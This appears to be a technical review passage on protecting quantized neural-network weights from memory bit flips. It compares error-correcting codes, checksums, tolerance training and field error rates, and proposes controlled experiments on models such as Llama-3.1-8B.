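Using fewer bits per weight also exposes less memory to flips. *MoRS* (2021), which models faults in low-voltage SRAM, tested LeNet-5 at several precisions. The network tolerated faults better with four-bit weights than with eight-bit ones. With one-bit weights, its accuracy fell by only 0.79 per cent when the voltage dropped from normal to the lowest level at which the memory still worked. But the eight-bit version was less tolerant than the 32-bit one, so fewer bits did not always help.

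### Protecting some bits more than others

A code that treats all bits alike devotes as much redundancy to the lowest bit as to the sign bit. Unequal error protection gives the more important bits a stronger code and may leave the rest unprotected.

If a SEC-DED code covers only the top four bits of each INT8 weight, sixteen weights share one 72-bit codeword and the overhead falls from 12.5 to 6.25 per cent. The four unprotected bits account for only 0.4 per cent of the squared error that flips cause. If the designer keeps the overhead at 12.5 per cent, a stronger code can correct two flips among the top halves of those sixteen weights. At a bit error rate of 0.001, the remaining squared error is then about a tenth of what it is when SEC-DED covers all eight bits.

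INT4 gains much less. The lower two bits of an INT4 weight account for 6 per cent of the squared error, and the uniform code leaves about the same share uncorrected at that rate. A stronger code on the top two bits would therefore reduce the error very little.

Chip designers have worked out a similar scheme for floating-point numbers. In *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), from the chipmaker AMD, flipped each bit position in turn in 16 models, including language models and image generators, to find the low-order bits that could go unprotected in all of them. They found six in FP16, four in BF16 and fifteen in 32-bit floats. Image generators that follow a text prompt were the most sensitive, and most of the other models could have had more bits left unprotected.

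Their code protects the sign and exponent most strongly, corrects single flips in the upper fraction bits and ignores the rest. They report savings of 37.5 to 62.5 per cent, which is the share of each 16-bit number left unprotected. The number of check bits falls far less, from 9 per 128 data bits in an ordinary SEC-DED code to 8. The hardware gains are larger. The coding circuit is 27.8 per cent smaller, and running the less important bits at a lower voltage cuts the energy per read by about 17 per cent for BF16.

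The AMD design applies only to results that the network computes during inference. Weights keep full protection, and Mubarik and colleagues say that intermediate results with fewer than eight bits have no low-order bits that can safely be left unprotected.

### Measurements at nearly equal memory

The closest measurement for integer weights comes from *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*. It used six INT8 networks of 18,000 to 70,000 parameters that predict quantities such as house prices or the remaining life of a jet engine. One version protected all bits with a SEC-DED code, which took 12.5 per cent extra memory, and another protected only the sign bits with a code that took about 2 per cent.

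At low fault rates, the full code reduced the extra prediction error caused by flips to 49 per cent of its unprotected level in the median network. The sign-bit code reduced it to 64 per cent, so it gave about 70 per cent of the full code's benefit with an eighth of the check bits. Most of the remaining damage came from the bit below the sign. When the researchers flipped single bits, that bit caused 32 per cent of the harm and the sign bit caused 56 per cent. Over a much wider range of fault rates, where most codewords contained several flips, neither code made a noticeable difference.

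The two versions still differ in total memory. The sign-bit code saves 10 per cent, which could give each weight most of another bit, but the study does not test how much that extra precision would help.

Guan and colleagues did hold memory constant in their tests, using eight bits per weight in both versions of ResNet-18. The version with check bits was clearly more accurate at a bit error rate of 0.0001, which agrees with the low INT8 threshold in the table. However, retraining had already made up for the lost precision, so the comparison does not measure the value of precision alone.

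The choice between precision and protection is much closer at INT4, but there is even less evidence to settle it. There seems to be no published test that fixes the total memory and varies the split, for example by comparing five-bit weights without an error-correcting code to INT4 weights with one.

### Choosing which weights to protect

Check bits can also be limited to some layers. Mubarik and colleagues added noise to one layer of Llama-3 8B at a time. Perplexity rose 12.5-fold for the least sensitive layer and about 175,000-fold for the most sensitive. In image classifiers, Rahaman and colleagues found that a small share of the weights accounted for most of the damage. Protecting the next 8 per cent of weights as well as the most harmful 1 per cent doubled the number of check bits and brought no gain.

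A bit's place value is not always a good guide to its importance. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* cites earlier work on small quantised networks in which an error in a higher-order bit often did less harm than one in a lower-order bit, because later layers masked the larger error. In *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020) therefore choose the bits by experiment. They use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to search for a set of bits whose protection preserves the network's performance with few check bits. They report substantially better results than with a simple baseline. However, the selection is specific to one network and one task, and an update to the weights may make it obsolete.

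### Replacing two's complement with distant codewords

DeepNcode, by Velčický and colleagues, protects against attackers and uses far more memory. It replaces each integer with a longer bit pattern, and an attacker has to flip several bits to turn one valid pattern into another.

The researchers first ran 7,500 simulated attacks on unprotected networks to find out which changes attackers make. The sign bit had flipped in 71 per cent of the changed INT4 weights and 80 per cent of the changed INT8 weights. They therefore gave integers that differ only in the sign bit the patterns that differ in the most bits. With DeepNcode's seven-bit patterns for INT4, 5 becomes 0101110 and −3 becomes 1010001, so turning 5 into −3 takes seven flips instead of the one needed in two's complement.

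| Format | Bits per stored weight | Extra memory | Average increase in flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | 7 to 9 | 75–125% | 6.6 to 7.6 times |
| INT8 | 12 to 14 | 50–75% | 11.3 to 12.4 times |

The method needs no retraining and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. For the last column, Velčický and colleagues took the weight changes made by attacks on ordinary networks and counted how many flips the same changes would take in the new encoding, rather than attacking protected networks.

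An attacker who knew the encoding would choose other changes, such as turning 5 into −8 instead of −3. The value −8 does more damage, and its pattern, 1111111, is only three flips away from the pattern for 5. The seven-bit code therefore guarantees a factor of three rather than seven. The patterns form a seven-bit Hamming code, so if the decoder uses them to repair single flips, two flips are enough to turn 5 into −8.

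A longer code makes better use of the same memory. Sixteen INT4 weights stored as seven-bit patterns take up 112 bits. A BCH code over all sixteen needs 106 and corrects up to six flips. At a bit error rate of 0.01, the BCH code fails in about one block in 10,000. If the seven-bit patterns correct one flip each, about one in 31 groups of sixteen weights contains a weight they cannot repair. The BCH code needs a more complicated decoder, but an attacker would have to flip at least seven bits in the same block to defeat the code.

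Decoding DeepNcode's patterns before every inference would add 37 per cent to the running time of a small INT4 classifier. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding only once every thousand inferences, because the Rowhammer attack they use as a reference flips about one bit every three seconds. Between decodings, however, the decoded weights are stored in memory as ordinary integers without protection.

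### Codes made of real numbers

A designer can detect errors without adding check bits by requiring the weights to satisfy certain equations and treating any violation as an error. Li, Cho and colleagues (2026) do this in *Repair Brain Damage*. Their simplest equation makes the last row of a layer's weight matrix the negative of the sum of the other rows. The layer's outputs should then add up to zero, so summing them detects most errors, including mistakes in the calculation itself.

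To correct errors, the method needs many more equations, each requiring a random weighted sum of the weights to be zero. Training does not need to change, because a projection can afterwards move the weights to the nearest values that satisfy all the equations. If the check fails later, the decoder uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the error matrix with the smallest total magnitude that would account for the violations. This usually finds the true errors if only a few weights are wrong.

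Li and colleagues protected the output layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 5,120 weights. Accuracy stayed stable with up to 210 wrong weights. The protection added no weights, but it required the layer to satisfy about 1,000 equations, which used roughly a fifth of its degrees of freedom. The classifier remained as accurate as before when no weights were wrong, which suggests that the layer didn't need all of its degrees of freedom for classification.

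None of these tests used integer weights, and rounding breaks the equations. If a column of 256 weights adds up to zero, rounding typically shifts the sum by 4 or 5 steps. A sign flip shifts it by 128 steps and is still easy to detect, but a flip in one of the lowest three or four bits can't be distinguished from the rounding errors. The simulated errors were also much easier to find than most bit flips in INT8, because their typical size was 2, probably dozens of times that of an ordinary weight.

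The sum rule could still hold after quantisation if the layer has one scale factor. After rounding, the encoder could change about four of the 256 weights by one step each so that the integers add up to exactly zero. Any single bit flip would then be detectable. If each output channel has its own scale factor, the rows do not share a step size, and the rule would have to apply within each row. The random equations cannot be corrected so simply, so the decoder would have to allow small violations.

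*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* offers some evidence that approximate rules can work with INT8. Its method, projection healing, trains the network so that each row of weights nearly follows a combination of 32 smooth curves. When a weight deviates sharply from this pattern, the program rebuilds it from the others. With this method, the networks tolerated about twice as many flips before their error rose by 5 per cent, compared with 1.6 times as many with a SEC-DED code. The method stores no check bits, but it more than doubles the computation. It did worse than the SEC-DED code at the lowest fault rates, and it works only in networks trained for it.

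### Checksums and a clean copy

Weights normally stay the same during inference, and most devices already keep a copy of the model file in permanent storage. A system can therefore store a short checksum for each group of weights, recompute it from time to time and reload any group whose checksum no longer matches. A checksum needs far fewer check bits than an error-correcting code because it does not have to locate the flipped bit.

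Velčický and colleagues describe two such schemes. RADAR uses a two-bit checksum for each group. Its reported detection rate is 96.1 per cent, with 5.6 kilobytes of extra memory for ResNet-18 and less than 1 per cent extra computation. HASHTAG compares hashes (short fingerprints of the data) and reportedly detects every attack on ResNet-18 with 1.8 kilobytes of extra memory. A SEC-DED code for the same network in INT8 would take about 1.5 megabytes.

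Reloading fails if the clean copy is damaged too, so that copy needs its own protection. An attacker who can flip bits in the checksums can also hide a change to the weights, so RADAR relies on secure memory inside the chip. With both schemes, the network may give wrong answers until the next check.

If no clean copy is available, the system can set a damaged group to zero. RADAR's memory use implies about 500 weights per group, so this would erase about 500 weights to remove one damaged weight. At a bit error rate of 0.0001, a third of the groups would contain at least one flip, and zeroing them all would ruin most networks. Large groups are therefore better suited to rare flips. When flips are frequent, the network needs a parity bit in each weight or a correcting code.

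Reloading the weights repairs damage from a particle strike, but a memory cell that is too weak for a low supply voltage is likely to fail again after the reload. For satellites in low orbit, *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* assumes about one flip per million bits a day. At that rate, ResNet-18 in INT8 would collect about 90 flips a day and take about three days to reach the threshold at which a SEC-DED code becomes worth more than a ninth bit of precision. A daily reload would keep it below that threshold without any check bits.

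A network's own outputs can also reveal bit flips. The operator stores a few test inputs with the scores that the undamaged network gives them, then reruns the inputs at intervals and compares the scores. Ten tests for every 10,000 ordinary inputs add only 0.1 per cent to the computation. The operator should compare the full scores, because many flips shift a score slightly without changing the final answer. The tests will still miss some flips, such as one in a weight whose input is zero in every test.

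Such tests can also correct errors if each weight has a parity bit. Parity identifies the damaged weight, and the program tries flipping each of its bits in turn until the network produces the stored scores again. For an INT8 weight this takes at most eight attempts. The method becomes impractical when many weights are damaged, because the scores match only when all of them are correct.

### Memory that comes with error correction

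On many machines the manufacturer has already made this choice. The stacked memory on AI processors usually includes check bits, and software cannot use them for extra precision. Servers often go further and protect against the failure of an entire memory chip. One scheme for DDR5, a current type of main memory, adds two 4-bit check symbols to every eight data symbols, according to Mubarik and colleagues. This takes 25 per cent more memory and lets the code repair any damage confined to one symbol.

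Stronger correction also needs larger circuits. The AMD group estimates that a BCH code that corrects two flips takes about four times the circuit area of a SEC-DED code. If the two flips are in adjacent bits, spreading neighbouring bits over two SEC-DED codewords corrects them just as well and takes 56 per cent of the BCH code's area.

On the NVIDIA A6000, the user can switch error correction off, which frees 6.25 per cent of the memory, enough for about half a bit more per INT8 weight or a quarter of a bit more per INT4 weight. In normal operation, flips in GPU memory are far rarer than three per million bits, so by squared error alone the extra precision would be the better choice even for INT8. But the check bits also protect the scale factors, the program and everything else in memory, and they make Rowhammer attacks considerably harder.

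## What would a fair test of a compressed and protected network look like?

Two groups tested Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and their results look contradictory. *RangeGuard* reports that the unprotected model fell to random guessing in every trial at a bit error rate of one in a billion. Rahaman and colleagues protected the same model with SANAI and saw no change in perplexity at a bit error rate of 6 per cent, which is 60 million times as high.

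Protection explains only part of this gap. The RangeGuard tests used BF16 weights, in which one exponent flip can be disastrous, while the SANAI tests used INT8. The RangeGuard tests also flipped bits in intermediate results. The smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, has 156 billion of these values and about 1 billion weights, so fewer than one flip in 150 hit a weight. The SANAI tests flipped only weights, and only in protected layers. One group scored multiple-choice answers and the other measured perplexity. A bit error rate means little without these details, and most pairs of published results differ in at least one of them.

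### The arrangement of flips can decide which method wins

Most experiments flip every stored bit independently with the same probability. This favours codes that correct a few flips per codeword, because when flips are independent, few codewords receive many more than the average. It also favours networks trained on random flips, because the test repeats their training conditions.

Tests that flip bits only in some layers, as SANAI's main tests do, favour methods that keep their check bits in other layers. Real damage is often local too. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, studied more than 60,000 chips of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory on AI processors, and found that errors usually stayed within one part of a chip. But that part can hold any layer. If the protected layers contain 20 per cent of the weights, a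 fault at a random address hits the other layers four times out of five. A fair test would therefore choose the damaged region at random.

Bursts favour codes that treat a group of neighbouring bits as one symbol, and layouts that spread neighbouring bits over many codewords. The RangeGuard comparison shows that the pattern of flips can reverse the ranking of two codes. Its baseline, which behaves like a code over 16-bit symbols, corrected every cluster of up to 16 flips but only 5 per cent of the cases with two separate flips. Lee and Yang's value-aware code corrected all of the separate pairs but only 0.2 per cent of the clusters. Weight nulling missed half of the 16-bit clusters and three quarters of the 32-bit ones.

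A burst test also needs an exact description of the bursts. Rahaman and colleagues report the same results for bursts as for independent flips, to the published decimal place, for two ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 3, 6 and 12 per cent. Either the bursts had the same effect as independent flips, or both tables contain the same runs.

Methods that use a fault's location have an advantage when faults are permanent. A cell stuck at 1 causes an error only when the correct bit is 0. That error returns after every reload and uses up the one correction that a SEC-DED code can make in that codeword. A decoder that is given the stuck cell's location can try both values for it, and the same code can then correct one further flip. Many low-voltage failures are permanent in this sense. Stutz and colleagues describe cells that fail at one voltage and keep failing at every lower one. A test that draws new random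 flips for every inference would leave out these persistent faults.

Attackers choose the worst flips, so average accuracy under random flips is a poor measure of resistance to attack. Secret layouts and codes guaranteed to correct a set number of errors are better suited to this setting. In a fair test, the attacker knows the code, and results with a leaked key are reported separately. Rahaman and colleagues did this for Qwen2-0.5B. The attack was harmless when the key was secret, but when the attacker had the key, 650 errors raised perplexity from about 18 to 1,170.

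A fair test should also account for the attacker's goal, because a test that measures only overall accuracy could miss an attack on a single category. In another test of SANAI, 10 to 20 bit flips made an unprotected ResNet-50 misclassify images of one chosen category as another about 98 per cent of the time. SANAI reduced this to about 8 per cent.

### Error rates in real memory

Designers cannot simply look up the right error rate. Recent HBM corrects many cell errors internally, and public sources give no common way to convert errors in the cells into errors that reach the processor. *REACH* (2026), which proposes error correction for HBM, defines its error rate at the memory's output.

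Field studies count error reports, and one faulty memory cell can produce many of them because it causes a new report each time the system reads it. Wu and colleagues collected 466 million reports of corrected errors over 27 months, but these came from only 10,817 cells on 808 chips. If each cell had one bad bit and each chip held 8 gigabytes, about 3 bits in a trillion were faulty at some point. An INT4 model with 8 billion weights would contain 0.1 such bits on average. This average is misleading because almost 99 per cent of the chips reported no corrected errors, while the others had about 13 faulty cells each.

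Uncorrectable errors cluster as well. *Cordial* (Gu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 80,000 HBM chips in machines that train large AI models. In 78 per cent of the failing banks (the grids of cells within a chip), the errors clustered in one or two groups of rows. More than 95 per cent of the rows that failed during operation did so without warning. Because the errors cluster, independent flips are a poor model of HBM failures.

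Such errors are rare on GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 double-bit errors on 848 NVIDIA GPUs in 855 days, or one per GPU every 62 years. All 32 occurred on just six GPUs, mostly while engineers were still testing the system. The logs omit single flips, which the hardware corrects, so we cannot tell from them how many flips would have reached an unprotected network. *RangeGuard* cites a Meta training run on 16,384 newer GPUs that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times in 54 days, or once per GPU every 34 years.

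Comparing memory generations is difficult even with field data. *RangeGuard* gives 5,600 uncorrectable errors per billion device-hours for HBM2 and 90 for HBM3. The HBM2 figure matches the counts of Wu and colleagues if it covers each of a chip's eight layers separately and includes errors found by routine memory scans, which can report the same fault many times. Counting only errors during normal operation gives about 350, so the improvement from HBM2 to HBM3 may be fourfold rather than sixtyfold.

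Low-voltage memory has far higher rates. Stutz and colleagues show one chip with 0.86 per cent of its bits failing, and 2.75 per cent at a lower voltage. A second chip had rates of 0.14 and 1.08 per cent. These are measurements of SRAM inside a processor, which is much too small for a 4-gigabyte language model. The table nevertheless applies each rate to 8 billion INT4 weights, or 32 billion bits, to show its scale:

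| Bit error rate | Flips in the weights | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a trillion | 0.1 | faulty HBM2 cells over 27 months, before correction |
| 1 in a billion | 32 | unprotected BF16 Llama-3.1-8B fails |
| 1 in a million | 32,000 | one day in low orbit, as assumed for the self-healing network |
| 0.000009 to 0.000047 | 0.3 to 1.5 million | GPUThor attack with error correction off |
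| 0.001 | 32 million | proposed cheaper HBM |
| 0.01 | 320 million | low-voltage SRAM |
| 0.12 | 3.8 billion | highest rate in the main SANAI tests |

*Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier* (Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues, 2025) proposes making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) cheaper by removing its internal error correction and having the processor correct up to one flipped bit in a thousand. Ordinary server memory has a far lower error rate, so results at 0.1 per cent and above apply to deliberately unreliable memory.

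### What a report should state

A report should start with the total number of stored bits. For $W$ weights of $b$ bits, with one $a$-bit scale factor for every $g$ weights and $C$ check bits, the total is

$$B=W\left(b+\frac{a}{g}\right)+C$$

With 16-bit scale factors for groups of 128, the INT4 model takes 33 billion bits, and a SEC-DED code adds 4.1 billion. The test should expose all of these bits to flips, including the check bits, or list the exceptions. Stating the number of flips as well as the rate lets readers compare models of different sizes.

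Researchers should measure error-free accuracy with the check bits in place and report it in absolute terms. Xie and colleagues report that their system keeps at least 97 per cent of its error-free accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 94 per cent on MMLU. Such ratios are useful, but they can be high even when the model was inaccurate to begin with.

Repeated trials matter most when flips are rare. In one RangeGuard test, flips could hit only the top exponent bits of Llama-3.2-1B, with an average of 0.15 flips per trial. One trial in a hundred collapsed to near random guessing, but about 86 of the hundred would have had no flip. With ten times as many flips, ten trials collapsed. Both results suggest that roughly one such flip in 15 causes a collapse. At low rates, it is therefore more efficient to run trials with exactly one, two or three flips and weight the results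 by how often each number occurs.

The report should give the spread of results and the share of trials that fail, because the mean may not resemble any actual trial. Rahaman and colleagues used one random seed for each error rate in their image tests and three for language models. At an error rate of 8 per cent, DistilGPT-2 had a mean perplexity of 1,746 with a standard deviation of 1,346. Even if none of 100 trials collapses, the true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent.

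To test the worst case, researchers need an attack designed for the protected network and more than one measure of damage. With 160 bit flips, SilentStriker, an attack that keeps a language model's text fluent, raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct only from 10.9 to 12.3 but lowered the model's MMLU score from 70 to 37 per cent.

Finally, a report should include the time and energy that decoding takes. Xie and colleagues state that their system retains 78 per cent of its throughput at an error rate of 0.001, which an accuracy table would not show. SANAI's chip circuit adds only 0.63 per cent to dynamic power, but it detects errors without correcting them, so the report should also measure the time and energy used by the software that does the correction.

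### Experiment 1: precision and codes at equal memory

The missing test would compare several ways of dividing the same amount of memory between precision and protection, using one model and one quantiser. Llama-3.1-8B is a good choice because earlier tests used it. Researchers could quantise it with GPTQ, using the same sample text and one 16-bit scale factor per 128 weights in every version. Keeping the scale factors free of flips at this stage would isolate the effect of flips in the weights.

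| Bits per weight, including check bits | Without a code | With a code | Code should win above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | INT8 | INT8, 7 check bits in the lowest bits of every 8 weights | 0.00002 |
| 8 | INT8 | INT6, 126 check bits per 64 weights | 0.00006 |
| 8 | INT8 | INT4, 252 check bits per 64 weights | 0.0013 |
| 6 | INT6 | INT4, 126 check bits per 64 weights | 0.0011 |
| 4 | INT4 | INT4, 7 check bits in the lowest bits of every 16 weights | 0.003 |

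The last column is a prediction from total squared error, by the same reasoning as for the 72-bit blocks. The embedded versions use SEC-DED codes. The others use BCH codes that correct 14 flips with 126 check bits and at least 28 with 252.

Each of the eight versions needs 100 trials at each of six error rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. If one perplexity measurement takes a minute, the trials will take 80 hours on one GPU. Measuring MMLU on a random subset of trials would reveal damage that perplexity does not show. For the BCH codes, the program can count the flips in each codeword instead of running a decoder, since miscorrections are extremely rare. The SEC-DED versions need a real decoder because three flips often cause a wrong correction.

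A second round should use the same number of flips in 32-bit clusters. Scrambling 32 bits flips 16 of them on average, which is more than the INT6 code can correct. The researchers should therefore test each code with and without spreading neighbouring bits over different codewords.

If INT6 with a code beats plain INT8 at a bit-flip rate of 0.0001, and its MMLU score without flips is within half a percentage point of plain INT8's, the result supports combining compression with protection. If plain INT8 stays ahead up to a rate of 0.001, extra precision is the better use of memory except on deliberately unreliable hardware. The two INT4 versions at the bottom of the table test whether a four-bit model has room for embedded check bits at all.

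### Experiment 2: tolerance training with embedded check bits

Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, with 5.5 million weights, is small enough to train many times. The experiment needs INT8 and INT4 networks, with four versions in each format. Two use ordinary quantisation-aware training and two use tolerance training with clipping and random flips. One version from each pair also has an embedded SEC-DED code. The check bits replace the lowest bit of seven weights in each 64-bit block, so the code takes no extra memory.

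In the versions with a code, the training program should write the check bits before it computes each loss, so that the network can adapt to the lost precision. Another version should get its check bits only after training, to measure how much this adaptation helps. Five training runs per version and 50 flip patterns per run would separate the effect of the code from chance differences between runs. The test should apply the same patterns to all versions, at flip rates from 0.01 to 1.5 per cent.

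The code will probably add less than one percentage point to a tolerant INT8 network's accuracy under random flips, so attacks may be a more informative test. The attacker should have 160, 320 or 640 flips, know the layout and place at least two flips in each codeword it targets. Because both flips in a pair can do damage, the code may increase the number of flips an attack needs by much less than a factor of two. The decoder can detect such a pair, so the experiment should compare leaving the damaged block unchanged with setting its eight or sixteen weights to zero.

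Combining tolerance training with the code succeeds if it beats either one alone at the same error rate, by more than the spread between training runs, and loses no more than half a point of clean accuracy. If it only matches tolerance training, the check bits use up precision without adding protection against random flips. They could still be worthwhile if an attacker needs clearly more flips to do the same damage.

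### Experiment 3: flips everywhere in a 4-bit language model

The third experiment would use the INT4 version of Llama-3.1-8B and expose every stored bit to flips. The model's 62.5 million scale factors contain 1 billion bits. At an error rate of one in a million, about 1,000 flips would hit scale factors. About 60 of these would hit the top exponent bit, each multiplying a group of 128 weights by 65,536. The 32,000 flips in the weights themselves may well do less harm.

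To find out, researchers should flip bits in the weights only, in the scale factors only, in the check bits only, and in all three together. They should compare these versions:

- no protection
- three copies of each scale factor with a majority vote, which takes 6 per cent more memory
- a SEC-DED code over weights and scale factors, which takes 12.5 per cent more
- both the copies and the code, which together take 19 per cent more
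- half of the weights in INT5 and no code, which takes 12 per cent more and shows what the same memory achieves as precision

At a bit-flip rate of 0.00001, the SEC-DED code should leave about 130 codewords uncorrected. These would contain about seven wrong scale-factor bits, and in roughly one trial in three, one of those bits would be a top exponent bit. Majority voting should leave only 0.3 wrong scale-factor bits in the whole model on average. At a rate of 0.0001, it would leave about 30, so voting would no longer be enough.

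The trials should include 32-bit clusters of flips as well as independent flips, and should test two memory layouts. One cluster can damage two scale factors, and therefore 256 weights, if the scale factors are stored together, but only one scale factor if each is stored beside its own group of weights. Repeating the experiment with MXFP4 would show whether the result depends on 16-bit scale factors.

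Suppose that, with every bit exposed to flips at a rate of 0.00001, the model with both protections stays within one MMLU point of its clean score in at least 99 of 100 trials. If the unprotected and half-INT5 versions fail to do so, that is good evidence for combining four-bit compression with error correction. If three copies of the scale factors work just as well without a code, the weights themselves need no check bits at that rate. If flips in the check bits cancel most of the code's benefit, earlier tests overstated the benefit of embedded codes by keeping those bits intact.
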